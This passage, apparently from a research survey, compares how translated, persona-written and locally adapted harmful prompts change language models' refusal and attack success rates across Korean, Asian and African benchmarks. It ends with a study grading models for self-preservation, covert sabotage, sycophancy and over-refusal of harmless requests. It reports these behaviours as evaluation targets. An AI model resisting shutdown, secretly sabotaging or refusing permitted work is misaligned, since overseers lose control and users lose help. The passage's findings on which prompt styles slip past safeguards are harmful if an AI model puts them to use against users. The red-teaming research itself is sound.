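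Protecting participants can also change who writes the prompts. The Korean researchers turned away seven applicants whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a risk of trauma, so the people most hurt by the prejudice may be missing. Some participants felt guilty about writing prejudiced prompts or hesitated to write them. If members of a group hold back more than outsiders do, comparing the two groups' success rates, as STAR does, will understate how much the members' knowledge helps.

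### Whether a model can play the author

Having a model write prompts in the persona of someone from a given background would be cheaper than recruiting people, and easier on them. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful requests as different people might put them. Some personas were experts at testing AI, and others were ordinary users with details such as age, ethnicity, religion and politics. The existing automated method succeeded in 11 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o, and adding personas raised the rate to between 13 and 28 per cent.

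*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models. Expert personas still helped on average, but the two ordinary-user personas that the researchers wrote by hand now did slightly worse than the method without personas, with success rates of 13 and 14 per cent against 15 per cent. Details about a person's life made the prompts more varied but did not reliably make them more successful.

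A persona can therefore change a score, but neither study compared its prompts with prompts written by real people who fit the persona. A "Korean" persona and a Korean author could shift the score by different amounts or in opposite directions. GPT-4o also wrote all the prompts and judged all the replies, so every persona shared that model's tendencies.

The later study does include a small, informal check. Eleven practitioners wrote personas, and ten of them described themselves in at least one. The resulting prompts surprised all eleven, who said they wouldn't have thought of going in those directions. Such surprises are useful for finding new failures, but they suggest that a short description of an author doesn't reproduce what that author would write. One participant said that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like members speaking. Deng and colleagues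 agree that personas can be stereotypical, and they recommend involving people with relevant experience when the stakes are high.

The practitioners also held back more when they wrote as themselves than when they wrote as an invented character. One said that writing "I" felt too close. Some Korean participants hesitated in a similar way, so asking authors to write from their own experience could by itself lower their success rate.

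Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real people directly, though the users were shoppers rather than attackers. They had GPT-4o play the customer in the same tasks and calculated how far its results were from those of each human group:

mismatch = sum over difficulty levels of (share of human conversations × |human success rate − simulated success rate|)

Among people aged 18 to 34, the mismatch was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were also more polite than the real ones and asked more questions.

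The mismatches are probably too high. With so few conversations at each difficulty level, chance alone would produce a mismatch of about 7 points. The researchers also used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to score the simulation, which exaggerates the gaps for the hardest and easiest tasks. These problems affect all five groups about equally, so they don't explain why the simulation fitted one group of Americans best. However, differences of a few points between groups could be due to chance. The simulated customers also had no assigned nationality, and giving them one might have moved their results closer to or further from the Indian or Nigerian results.

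The results also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point difference is larger than any gap between countries among the human customers. If a "Korean" and an "American" persona led to different scores, an evaluator would need to repeat the test with several models writing the prompts, and compare at least a sample of those prompts with ones written by Koreans and Americans.

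## Translated prompts compared with locally adapted ones

An author in Seoul would probably set a prompt in Korea, whereas a benchmark translated from English keeps its American setting. Several research teams have measured the effect of the setting by writing harmful requests in two versions, one with the original setting and one with a local one. They tested whether models refuse, so their results may not apply to flattery.

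### One source prompt, two versions

The researchers start from a request in English. They make a direct translation, which keeps the people, places and institutions, and a local adaptation, which keeps the intent but moves the request to another country. The same model answers both, the same judge scores the answers, and the researchers subtract:

effect of adaptation = attack success rate on adapted prompts − attack success rate on translated prompts

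A positive difference means that the model gave unsafe answers more often when the setting was local. Neither the choice of subject nor the language can explain this difference, because both versions come from the same source and are in the same language. But the setting explains the whole difference only if adaptation changes nothing else.

### Higher attack success in four Asian languages

For *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) made 500 pairs of translated and locally adapted prompts in each of four languages. They took English requests from existing safety datasets and sorted them into 12 categories, such as privacy violations and hate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions. For the adaptations, it reduced each request to its basic intent and added local details from news articles, legal information and online communities.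 Experts on each language and culture had collected this material, and they checked that the finished prompts sounded natural and kept their intent.

Four openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Language | Translated prompts | Adapted prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
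| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 |

Adaptation raised the rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. The smallest and largest increases were both in Khmer, at 2.6 points for EXAONE 3.5 and 18.6 for Gemma 3, whose rate rose from 15.6 to 34.2 per cent.

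Choi, Lim and Kim give no confidence intervals. With 500 prompts in each version, we estimate a standard error of up to about 3 points for one model in one language, so the smallest increases could be due to chance, but the average increase for each language is too large for that. The increases in all 16 comparisons are weaker evidence than 16 independent increases would be, because the four models answered the same prompts and one model wrote all of them.

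The rate also rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of category and language. The four decreases were in false or misleading information in Korean (15.5 points), illegal activities in Khmer (9.2), sensitive information about organisations in Korean (3.0) and illegal activities in Japanese (1.5). Choi, Lim and Kim don't explain these exceptions.

They interpret the increases as national risk profiles, with crime, security and prejudice between groups standing out in Korea, and sexual content and insults in Japan. But each combination contains only about 42 pairs, so many of the differences between categories may be noise. The increases were most uniform for privacy violations, where adaptation added 10.3 to 14.5 points in every language.

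### Changes in severity and intent

Adaptation can change how serious a request is. One English request is for an article insulting black people in New York. The Korean adaptation targets people from the Gyeongsang region, and the Japanese one targets people from Kansai. The accusation also changes, from laziness in English to violence in Korean and rudeness in Japanese. A model might comply more often with the Korean request because it is poor at detecting Korean prejudices, or because it treats regional insults as less serious than racial ones in any country. Either would raise the attack success rate, so the rate doesn't show which explanation is correct.

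Some of the translations were also poor tests of their category. GPT-4.1 rated how well each prompt fitted its category on a scale from 0 to 5. The Japanese translations averaged only 0.56 for toxic language and 1.43 for sexual content, while the adaptations averaged 4.25 and 4.83. A prompt that barely fits the toxic language category is unlikely to produce a toxic answer. These two categories had the largest increases in Japanese, at 14.1 and 20.0 points. Without them, the average increase falls from 7.9 points to about 6.1.

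Poor fit doesn't explain the whole effect, though. In Thai, the two versions fitted their categories almost equally well, with average ratings of 4.17 and 4.31, yet Thai had the largest increase in attack success.

### When people write the adaptations

For *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers, rather than a model, adapted 100 harmful English requests to African settings. Translators then corrected machine translations of the original and adapted requests into seven African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers also tested both sets in English. The table gives the average attack success rate for nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.2. We calculated these averages from the published results.

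| Language of the prompts | Original setting | African setting | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 17.0% | +11.2 |
| African languages | 15.3% | 20.5% | +5.2 |

The rate rose for all nine models, both in English and on average in the African languages, so the effect isn't limited to small models or to model-written prompts. The English result also rules out poor translation as the only cause, because those prompts needed no translation.

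But the adapted requests may have been easier to comply with for reasons unrelated to Africa. Akinode and colleagues say that the adaptations are usually richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them. One original is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, and its adaptation is a question about the tactics schools use to cheat in Ugandan national exams. A journalist or an examiner could plausibly ask the second question, so answering it is easier to justify.

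### Changing only the local details

The effect can disappear or reverse when the two versions are more alike. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) kept most of each sentence the same in both versions. A model filled in either general terms or the names of local groups, institutions and events, and sometimes rephrased the words around them. The study tested 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages and another 500 in up to 44.

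Local details lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on the first set and six of seven on the second. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts in either version, so their rates could not fall much.

The two kinds of prompt differ more on individual requests than on average. When Neuwinger and colleagues switched between general and local details and kept the rest of the wording fixed, both versions led to unsafe answers about equally often, but not always for the same requests. Of the requests that produced an unsafe answer in at least one version, only 40 to 45 per cent did so in both. A team that tested only translations would therefore report about the right failure rate but miss many of the requests that fail with local details.

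A prompt's success can depend on which details its author picks, even within the same culture. Neuwinger and colleagues tried several sets of details in each sentence. If they had tried only one, they would have missed about half of the sentences that led to an unsafe answer with at least one set.

They also warn that naming a local extremist group or using a regional slur can make a request more severe than the English original. A model that refuses the local version more often may simply be responding to the greater severity. The Ugandan exam question, by contrast, seems milder than its source, so differences in severity can bias the comparison in either direction.

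Choi, Lim and Kim rewrote whole scenarios and tested small models from 2024 and 2025, while Neuwinger and colleagues changed a few words and tested mostly newer and larger models. Either difference could explain why their results conflict. TukaBench makes the difference in rewriting a more likely explanation, because richer rewriting raised attack success there even in recent models.

### Four African languages inside the models

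*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compares literal and localised prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts, and co-authors who spoke each language then rewrote the corrected translations to suit local life and ways of speaking. The researchers examined the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt, because they considered LLM judges too unreliable in these languages to measure attack success.

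In English, these numbers differ in a consistent way between harmful and safe prompts, and earlier research has linked that difference to refusal. Oppong and colleagues calculated how much of it appears in another language:

retained signal = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is the average of the internal numbers for harmful prompts minus their average for safe prompts. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. A value of 100 means the other language has the full English signal, and a negative value means its signal points the opposite way.

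They report this figure for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving 12 combinations of model and language. In 11 of them, both kinds of prompt retained less than 10 per cent of the English signal. The exception was Llama in Swahili, where literal prompts retained about 27 per cent and localised ones about 28. Literal prompts retained more of the signal in 10 of the 12 cases, but the two versions never differed by more than about 3 percentage points.

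The models' output shows no clear effect of localisation either. Across four models, the average probability of a standard refusal phrase was 1.05 per cent for literal prompts and 1.15 per cent for localised ones. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently, but the low averages suggest that these models seldom refuse in these languages, which would leave little room for a local setting to reduce refusals.

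Native speakers also read the replies and found that some repeated the prompt or switched to another language. One model inserted Bible verses into its replies to Twi prompts. Such replies don't help someone planning harm, but they aren't refusals either.

### Replies that are neither harmful nor refusals

An evaluator who counts only successful attacks will record non-engagement, meaning an irrelevant or incoherent reply, as safe. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 5,500 test cases from 10 countries, counts non-engagement separately.

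For each country, 450 cases are harmful requests. Half of the harms they cover come from a list shared by all countries, and half from a local list. The Korean list, for example, includes fraud involving *jeonse*, a large lump-sum deposit that tenants pay on a home. The other 100 cases are everyday requests that contain a local taboo, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye. Models proposed the harms and taboos and wrote the requests, and two native-speaker annotators per country chose among the candidates. A model then reworked each selected harmful request into the final test prompts.

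The XL-SafetyBench team tested 27 models developed for particular countries or languages. Attack success and non-engagement had a correlation of −0.81, so the models that seemed safest often failed to engage. The team notes that arithmetic accounts for part of this, since

attack success + refusal + non-engagement = 100%

If every model refused equally often, the correlation would be −1. The split between refusal and non-engagement is more informative:

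| Model | Language | Attack success | Refusal | Non-engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Param2 17B | Hindi | 24.2% | 3.1% | 72.7% |
| Sarvam 105B | Hindi | 34.7% | 63.7% | 1.6% |
| CroissantLLM | French | 8.0% | 29.1% | 62.9% |
| Teuken 7B | German | 17.6% | 28.0% | 54.4% |

Param2 refused only 3 per cent of the requests, while Sarvam refused 64 per cent, yet Param2 seems safer if they are compared only by attack success. Four of the seven local models with attack success below 35 per cent failed to engage more often than they refused. The ten large international models in the same study almost always engaged, so a low attack success rate among them usually meant refusal.

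*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) found much more non-engagement in Somali, a language that small models can barely use, than in English. Dahir gave four models 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali translations that he had checked as a native speaker. The translations kept the original setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled most of the replies, and Dahir labelled the few that it declined to judge.

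| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Aya gave harmful answers to 17 prompts in English and 4 in Somali, so it looks safer in Somali when judged by attack success but far less safe when judged by refusals. Dahir also tested the models' Somali with 50 harmless prompts. Aya answered 2 per cent of these helpfully and refused 34 per cent, a higher refusal rate than for harmful prompts. Gemma did best of the four models, with helpful answers to 32 per cent. Much of the drop in refusals from English to Somali probably reflects the models' poor Somali rather than greater compliance with harmful requests.

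*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a similar problem in Yoruba, where three models refused none of the prompts. It recommends publishing any safety score together with how often the model understood or engaged with requests.

Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In TukaBench, three native speakers per language labelled replies from five models to the same 50 prompts. The models refused only 27 per cent of the time in Igbo, compared with 62 per cent in Swahili. The share of harmful replies alone would make them look safer in Igbo, at 22 per cent compared with 29 per cent in Swahili, but 51 per cent of the Igbo replies were neither harmful nor refusals. An automated judge might miss this, because GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers on only 58 per cent of the Igbo replies.

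### How non-engagement can distort the comparison

If a model understands adapted prompts better than translated ones, its attack success rate can rise even if it is just as willing to refuse. Here is an invented example with 100 prompts in each version:

| Reply | Translated prompts | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 30 |
| Refusal | 40 | 60 |
| Non-engagement | 40 | 10 |

Adapting the prompts to a local setting raised attack success by 10 points compared with translation alone. But the model refused two thirds of the requests it engaged with in both versions (40 of 60 translated prompts and 60 of 90 adapted ones). The local setting made the prompts easier to understand but did not change how cautious the model was.

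Non-engagement could explain part of Choi, Lim and Kim's result, because they didn't count it. They rated the adapted prompts as more plausible than the translations in all four languages, which is consistent with models following the adapted prompts more easily. Non-engagement is most likely in Khmer, because models were trained on little Khmer text.

In TukaBench, non-engagement rose instead, from about 9 per cent with the original setting to 19 per cent with the African one, averaged over English and the African languages. Among the remaining replies, adaptation reduced refusals from about 84 to 75 per cent. Better comprehension therefore can't account for the rise in attack success.

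Non-engagement also rose in English, from about 2 to 7 per cent, although these models understand English well. Some replies counted as non-engagement may be vague answers to less direct requests rather than failures to understand them.

### What the pairs leave open about authors

A local setting can change how often a model refuses, although the direction depends on the model and on how much of the prompt the researchers rewrite. The resulting gap between two groups of authors depends on how often each group chooses a local setting:

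gap due to setting = difference in the share of local prompts × effect of a local setting

In an invented example, Korean authors set 80 per cent of their prompts in Korea, while American authors set 20 per cent of theirs there and have them all translated into Korean. If a Korean setting raises the attack success rate by 9.1 points, as in the study by Choi, Lim and Kim, the rate will be about 5.5 points higher for the Korean authors' prompts than for the American authors' prompts. Nobody knows the real shares, because the experimenters decided which prompts would have a local setting.

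Prompt authors also choose between harms that exist everywhere and harms specific to their country. This choice made little difference in XL-SafetyBench, where the ten international models had an average attack success rate of 45.3 per cent for harms on the local lists and 44.2 per cent for those on the shared list. Both kinds of prompt contained local details, so the comparison measures the effect of the choice of harm, not the effect of local details. XL-SafetyBench also kept only prompts that had already succeeded against another model, which may have reduced the difference.

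How an author presents a local detail may matter more. In XL-SafetyBench, the same ten models recognised a taboo 83.2 per cent of the time when it was the focus of a short question, but only 49.9 per cent of the time when it was a minor detail in a longer request. Two authors who know the same taboo could therefore reach very different conclusions about a model, depending on how prominent they make it in their prompts.

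Native speakers wrote or checked many of the adapted prompts in these studies, but no study had a second group from another country adapt the same requests for comparison. An American who had lived in Nairobi for years might write much the same Kenyan prompts as someone born there, in which case local knowledge would matter rather than the author's own cultural background.

TukaBench comes closest to comparing authors. People based in Nigeria wrote another 343 harmful prompts in English without seeing the original benchmark. In English, the nine models gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.5 per cent of these, compared with 5.8 per cent of the original prompts and 17.0 per cent of the adapted ones. Some of the gap could be because the new prompts covered subjects that the original benchmark lacked, or because the researchers used GPT-5.2 to remove prompts that it easily refused. The filter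 can't have been very strict, though, since GPT-5.2 still refused 83 per cent of the remaining English prompts. To measure the authors' own contribution, the researchers would have needed prompts on the same subjects, written by people from elsewhere and put through the same filter.

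## Separating the language of a prompt from its setting

If an author in Seoul writes a prompt in Korean about Korea and an author in Ohio writes one in English about the United States, the prompts differ in both language and setting. A gap between the scores on these prompts could come from the language, the setting or both together. Separating these effects requires four versions of the same request, pairing each language with each setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way by the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute.

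### Two changes, four versions

Here is an invented example. The numbers show how harmful a model's answers are, from 0 to 100.

| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 34 |
| Korean | 28 | 26 |

A main effect is the average difference that changing one factor makes across both versions of the other factor. Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 12 points in the US setting and by 8 in the Korean setting, so the main effect of language is a drop of 10 points. Changing the setting from the US to Korea lowers the score by 6 points in English and by 2 in Korean, so the main effect of setting is a drop of 4 points.

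An interaction means that the effect of one change depends on the other. Here the interaction is 12 − 8 = 4 points. Starting from the setting gives the same answer, 6 − 2 = 4.

The author in Ohio would produce the 40 and the author in Seoul the 26. From those two numbers alone, we couldn't tell how much of the 14-point gap comes from language. If we change the language first, language accounts for 12 points and setting for 2, but if we change the setting first, language accounts for 8 and setting for 6.

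Lee and colleagues use these formulas, where V is the average harm score for a version:

language difference = V(English) − V(Korean)

setting difference = V(English, US) − V(English, Korea)

interaction = [V(English, US) − V(Korean, US)] − [V(English, Korea) − V(Korean, Korea)]

A positive language or setting difference means that the answers to the Korean version were less harmful. Neither difference is quite a main effect, because the language difference comes from tasks with no national setting and the setting difference comes only from English prompts. Calculated from English prompts alone, the setting difference in the invented table would be 6 points rather than 4.

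### How the team wrote and scored the prompts

The benchmark has 1,235 tasks about threats to national security and public safety, such as weapons, organised crime and leaks of military information. Of these, 565 are not tied to a particular country, so they exist only in English and Korean. The other 670 exist in all four versions, which brings the total to 3,810 harmful prompts.

Native speakers adapted the prompts, and the team barred them from using AI tools. They replaced American institutions, places and people with Korean ones of a similar role and scale. Matching role and scale helps keep the severity of a request the same. They then translated the prompts, and translated them back into English as a check. A task with a local setting took 30 to 60 minutes.

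Each task has its own list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. The questions carry weights from 1 to 3 according to the seriousness of the harm:

harm score = total weight of the questions answered yes / total weight of all the questions

Three LLM judges voted on every question. On a sample that people had also marked, agreement between the panel and the human verdicts was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 between two people. The panel was least reliable on prompts translated into Korean without adaptation, where its harm scores correlated at 0.75 with scores based on human verdicts, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the other three versions.

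Every harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which tests for over-refusal. The 14 models included five closed models (among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5), five open models (such as DeepSeek V3.2), and four models from Korean companies.

### Less harmful answers in Korean

Harm scores fell for most models whenever either the language or the setting became Korean.

| Change | Held fixed | Models with a lower harm score |
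|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | No national setting | 12 of 14 |
| English to Korean | US setting | 13 of 14 |
| English to Korean | Korean setting | 12 of 14 |
| US to Korean setting | English | 14 of 14 |
| US to Korean setting | Korean | 11 of 14 |

The average language difference was 10.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.3 to 11.1), and the average setting difference was 4.5 points (3.8 to 5.2). These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 14 models' results were independent, although all the models answered the same prompts. Lee and colleagues' summary gives the language effect as about 2.65 times the setting effect, but these two averages give a ratio of 2.3. Both ratios compare results from different sets of tasks.

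It also hides large differences between models. The first two columns below leave out refusals, so they show how much less harmful the answers were when a model answered. The interaction column includes all replies.

| Model | Language difference | Setting difference | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | 19.0 | 5.0 | −1.8 |
| K-EXAONE (Korean) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 7.7 |
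| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | 8.0 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

For Mistral, nearly all of the drop came from the language. For Gemini and Qwen, only the setting lowered the score.

A positive interaction means that the Korean language lowered harm less when the setting was already Korean. Ten of the 14 models had one, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.18). Because one or two of 14 tests may look significant by luck, Lee and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, and only K-EXAONE and Kanana 2 passed it. They suggest that in these models the Korean language and the Korean setting partly duplicate each other, so the second adds little. But the models' Korean origin doesn't explain this, since HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open, the other two Korean models, had small negative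 interactions.

The paper gives no average for the effect of setting in Korean prompts, but it can be calculated from the interaction, which equals the setting difference in English minus the setting difference in Korean. The interaction averaged 1.8 points across the 14 models, so a Korean setting lowered the harm score by a little under 3 points on average when the prompt was in Korean. For Kanana 2, the interaction is larger than the setting difference in English, so a Korean setting probably made its answers to Korean prompts more harmful.

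Small averages like these hide many changes in both directions. In 1,824 cases, changing only the setting changed whether a model answered or refused. The model refused only the Korean version in 59 per cent of these cases and only the US version in 41 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered one request set in Dallas but refused it when it was set in Incheon, citing local law. It also refused a request that named a well-known militant group, but treated the same request about a Korean criminal network as fiction.

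### More refusals of harmless requests

The refusal rates suggest that the closed models, at least, have not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so their lower harm scores may not be an improvement.

| Version | Harmful, closed models | Harmful, open models | Harmless, closed models | Harmless, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US or no setting | 61.2% | 23.2% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
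| Korean, US or no setting | 65.9% | 26.5% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 25.4% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 29.2% | 14.7% | 7.9% |

From the first version to the last, closed models' refusal rates rose 7.0 points on harmful requests and 7.7 points on harmless ones, so the extra caution wasn't selective. Open models did somewhat better, with rises of 6.0 points on harmful requests and 3.3 points on harmless ones.

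For closed models, switching to Korean and moving the setting to Korea each raised refusals of harmless requests by about 4 points. For open models, the setting had the larger effect, at about 2 points compared with just over 1 for language. The mix of tasks may explain some of these differences, because the first two rows include the 565 tasks without a national setting and the last two don't.

Refusals explain only part of the lower harm scores. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, the average language difference was still 9.9 points and the setting difference 3.8. To check whether the judges had caused the pattern, they also used human verdicts. With these, the language difference was positive for all five models in the sample, but significant for only two. Korean replies had about half as many characters as English ones but more tokens, the units in which models process text, so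 it is hard to say whether they were really shorter.

### What changed when the requests were plain

Most of the original prompts surrounded a harmful request with other text meant to get it past a model's safeguards. To find out whether this text mattered, Lee and colleagues had a model reduce every task to a plain request of one or two sentences, had people review the results, and then measured how often the 14 models complied.

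Models complied with 9.6 per cent of the plain requests on average, and the language difference shrank from about 10 points to 0.9. Compliance in Korean was 4.5 points lower for closed models and 6.0 points higher for open models, and these differences largely cancel out in the average. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 were more cautious in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two showed almost no difference.

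The drop from 10 points to 0.9 is partly an artefact of changing the measure along with the prompts. The first figure is a difference in weighted harm scores, and the second is a difference in compliance rates. The refusal rates for the original prompts allow a fairer comparison. Based on those rates, switching to Korean reduced compliance by 4.7 points for closed models and 3.3 points for open ones. Rewording the prompts plainly left the closed models' result almost unchanged but reversed the open models' result.

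The reversal seems to come from how the authors worked. They wrote in English and refined their prompts by trying them on American models, so the prompts may have relied on details of wording that translation removed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result from a small test by Google, in which translation weakened 74 per cent of a set of attacks developed in English, especially the most successful ones. Some weakening would be expected in any language, because prompts picked for their success on one test tend to do worse on the next.

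For open models, part of the apparent effect of language comes from where and how the authors developed their prompts. A team that had refined its prompts in Korean might have found these models safer in English. Korean itself seems to make closed models more cautious, which is consistent with their refusals of harmless requests. The plain-request results provide less evidence about setting, because Lee and colleagues analyse only the language difference for them.

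### Why other studies found the opposite

In the study of four Asian languages by Choi and colleagues, moving a Korean prompt's setting to Korea raised attack success by 9.1 points, but the same step in the four-version design lowered the harm score by a little under 3 points. Two other Korean benchmarks support Choi's result. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its adapted Korean prompts were more effective than direct translations, although it shares two authors and a similar method with Choi's study, so the two aren't fully independent. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which combines text with images, also reports failures that translated prompts don't reveal, but it includes newly written requests about Korea as well as adapted ones.

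The African benchmark by Akinode and colleagues also compares language and setting, but both effects have the opposite sign from those in the Korean study. Averaged over nine models, switching from English to African languages raised attack success by 9.5 points in the original setting and 3.5 in an African one. Switching to an African setting raised it by 11.2 points in English and 5.2 in African languages, and the effect was larger in English for eight of the nine models. As in the Korean study, making both changes together had less effect than the sum of the separate effects.

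The four studies for which a direct comparison is possible differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who adapted the prompts | What they changed | Size of models | Harmful answers in a local setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | A model, with expert checks | Whole scenarios | 7 to 12 billion parameters | More |
| Akinode and colleagues | Native speakers | Often much of the request | Mostly large | More |
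| Neuwinger and colleagues | A model | Names and nearby words | 8 to 70 billion parameters | Mostly fewer |
| Lee and colleagues | Native speakers | Names, places and institutions | Mostly large | Mostly fewer |

Whether people or machines adapted the prompts can't alone explain the conflict, because both methods appear on each side. People may be better at finding weaknesses. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), human testers got harmful answers 76 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for machine-translated prompts. If so, the Korean team's hand-adapted prompts should have produced more harmful answers, but they produced fewer.

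Model size may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation either, since an African setting raised attack success in large models too. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two versions of Apertus, a Swiss model. On one set of requests, local details raised the attack success rate of the 8-billion-parameter version from 10.1 to 12.2 per cent, but lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 13.0 to 6.0 per cent. On the other set, they lowered the rate for both versions.

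Lee and colleagues reran the older MultiJail benchmark on 13 models and found a clearer effect of model size for language. A small Llama model gave unsafe answers 17.4 percentage points more often in languages with little training data than in well-covered ones. The gap was 9.4 points for EXAONE 3.5, which was also in Choi's study, and under 2 points for most of the large models. Nobody has reported results for Choi's four models on the Korean team's prompts, but this would be easy to test because 791 of the 1,235 tasks are public.

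The studies also scored answers differently. Choi's judge gave a single verdict on each answer, while the Korean team added up weighted scores from a set of questions. The pattern persisted when the team instead counted an answer as harmful if it met the criterion in any one question. The weights are therefore an unlikely cause, but the questions themselves could still be one, because they check for specific content that a general judge might not require. The judges were also least reliable on unadapted Korean translations, one of the two versions this comparison needs.

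In the Korean study, adaptation may have weakened the prompts because they had been refined in English. That doesn't explain the results from Neuwinger and colleagues, where local details mostly lowered attack success even on simple, direct requests.

With the Korean study included, the amount of rewriting is still the only difference in the table that matches the direction of the results. Models gave more harmful answers when adapters rewrote the requests more heavily. With only four studies, this could be a coincidence. To find out, someone would have to adapt the same requests both lightly and heavily, then give both versions to the same models.

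In all four comparisons, the researchers also started with English requests and moved the setting elsewhere, so the local version was always the altered one. They never took requests first written in Korean or Swahili and moved the setting to the United States. An author in Seoul who writes from scratch isn't adapting an existing prompt, so we can't assume that either the rise or the fall applies to her work.

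## Sycophancy, political bias and sabotage in culturally specific scenarios

Most comparisons of translated and adapted prompts test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Traits such as flattery and political bias vary in degree, so evaluators often have a judge grade them on a scale. In *CuBEs*, which also surveyed raters in 12 countries, Ayad and colleagues tested whether setting a scenario in a particular country changes those grades.

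### How the scenarios and scores were made

Ayad and colleagues started from Bloom, Anthropic's tool for automated evaluation, and added a country to each of its steps. They tested 13 models for six behaviours:

- self-preservation, or resisting shutdown and modification
- delusional sycophancy, or reinforcing a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs
- instructed sabotage, or secretly carrying out a harmful side task that the model's instructions ask for
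- political bias, or departing from a neutral stance
- self-preferential bias, or favouring its own output when it should judge impartially
- implicit stereotyping, or treating people according to assumptions about their group without stating them

For each behaviour and country, a model first works out what the behaviour might look like there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes nine scenarios, three each on work, health and family life. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model, plays the user and tries to draw out the behaviour without revealing that the conversation is a test. It then grades the conversation from 1 (no sign of the behaviour) to 10 (strongly present).

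The researchers also ran nine scenarios per behaviour with no country named, as a baseline. They ran about 9,100 conversations in total, all in English.

The country scenarios aren't adapted copies of the baseline ones, so a scenario set in Egypt can differ from the baseline in its subject, its stakes and how much pressure it puts on the model being tested, as well as in its setting. When Ayad and colleagues chose a model to write the scenarios, they told their annotators that stating a user's nationality wasn't enough. Sonnet won 32 of its 40 comparisons with other models by building the country into the situation.

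Some models also had more than one role. Sonnet took the test it had written. Gemini 3 Flash was chosen to simulate the user because it elicited nearly as much bad behaviour as the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 (average scores of 4.09 and 4.32), but Gemini 3 Flash had also graded that comparison.

### Political bias changed most

The table shows some of the largest and smallest differences between the baseline and the average of the 12 countries.

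| Model and behaviour | No country | Average of 12 countries | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 | −6.78 to −5.32 |
| Kimi K2, sabotage | 4.67 | 8.31 | 0.98 to 6.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, political bias | 5.56 | 2.42 | −5.53 to −0.67 |
| GPT-4o, stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 | 0.49 to 4.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, political bias | 2.56 | 2.45 | −1.91 to 1.37 |
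| GPT-5.4, political bias | 3.89 | 3.91 | −2.41 to 2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, self-preferential bias | 8.22 | 8.25 | −1.45 to 2.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, delusional sycophancy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 to 0 |

On political bias, Sonnet went from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. In the Egyptian scenarios it averaged only 1.2.

We averaged the changes across all 13 models to see which behaviours changed consistently. The last column counts the models whose interval excludes zero.

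| Behaviour | Average change when a country is named | Clear changes, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
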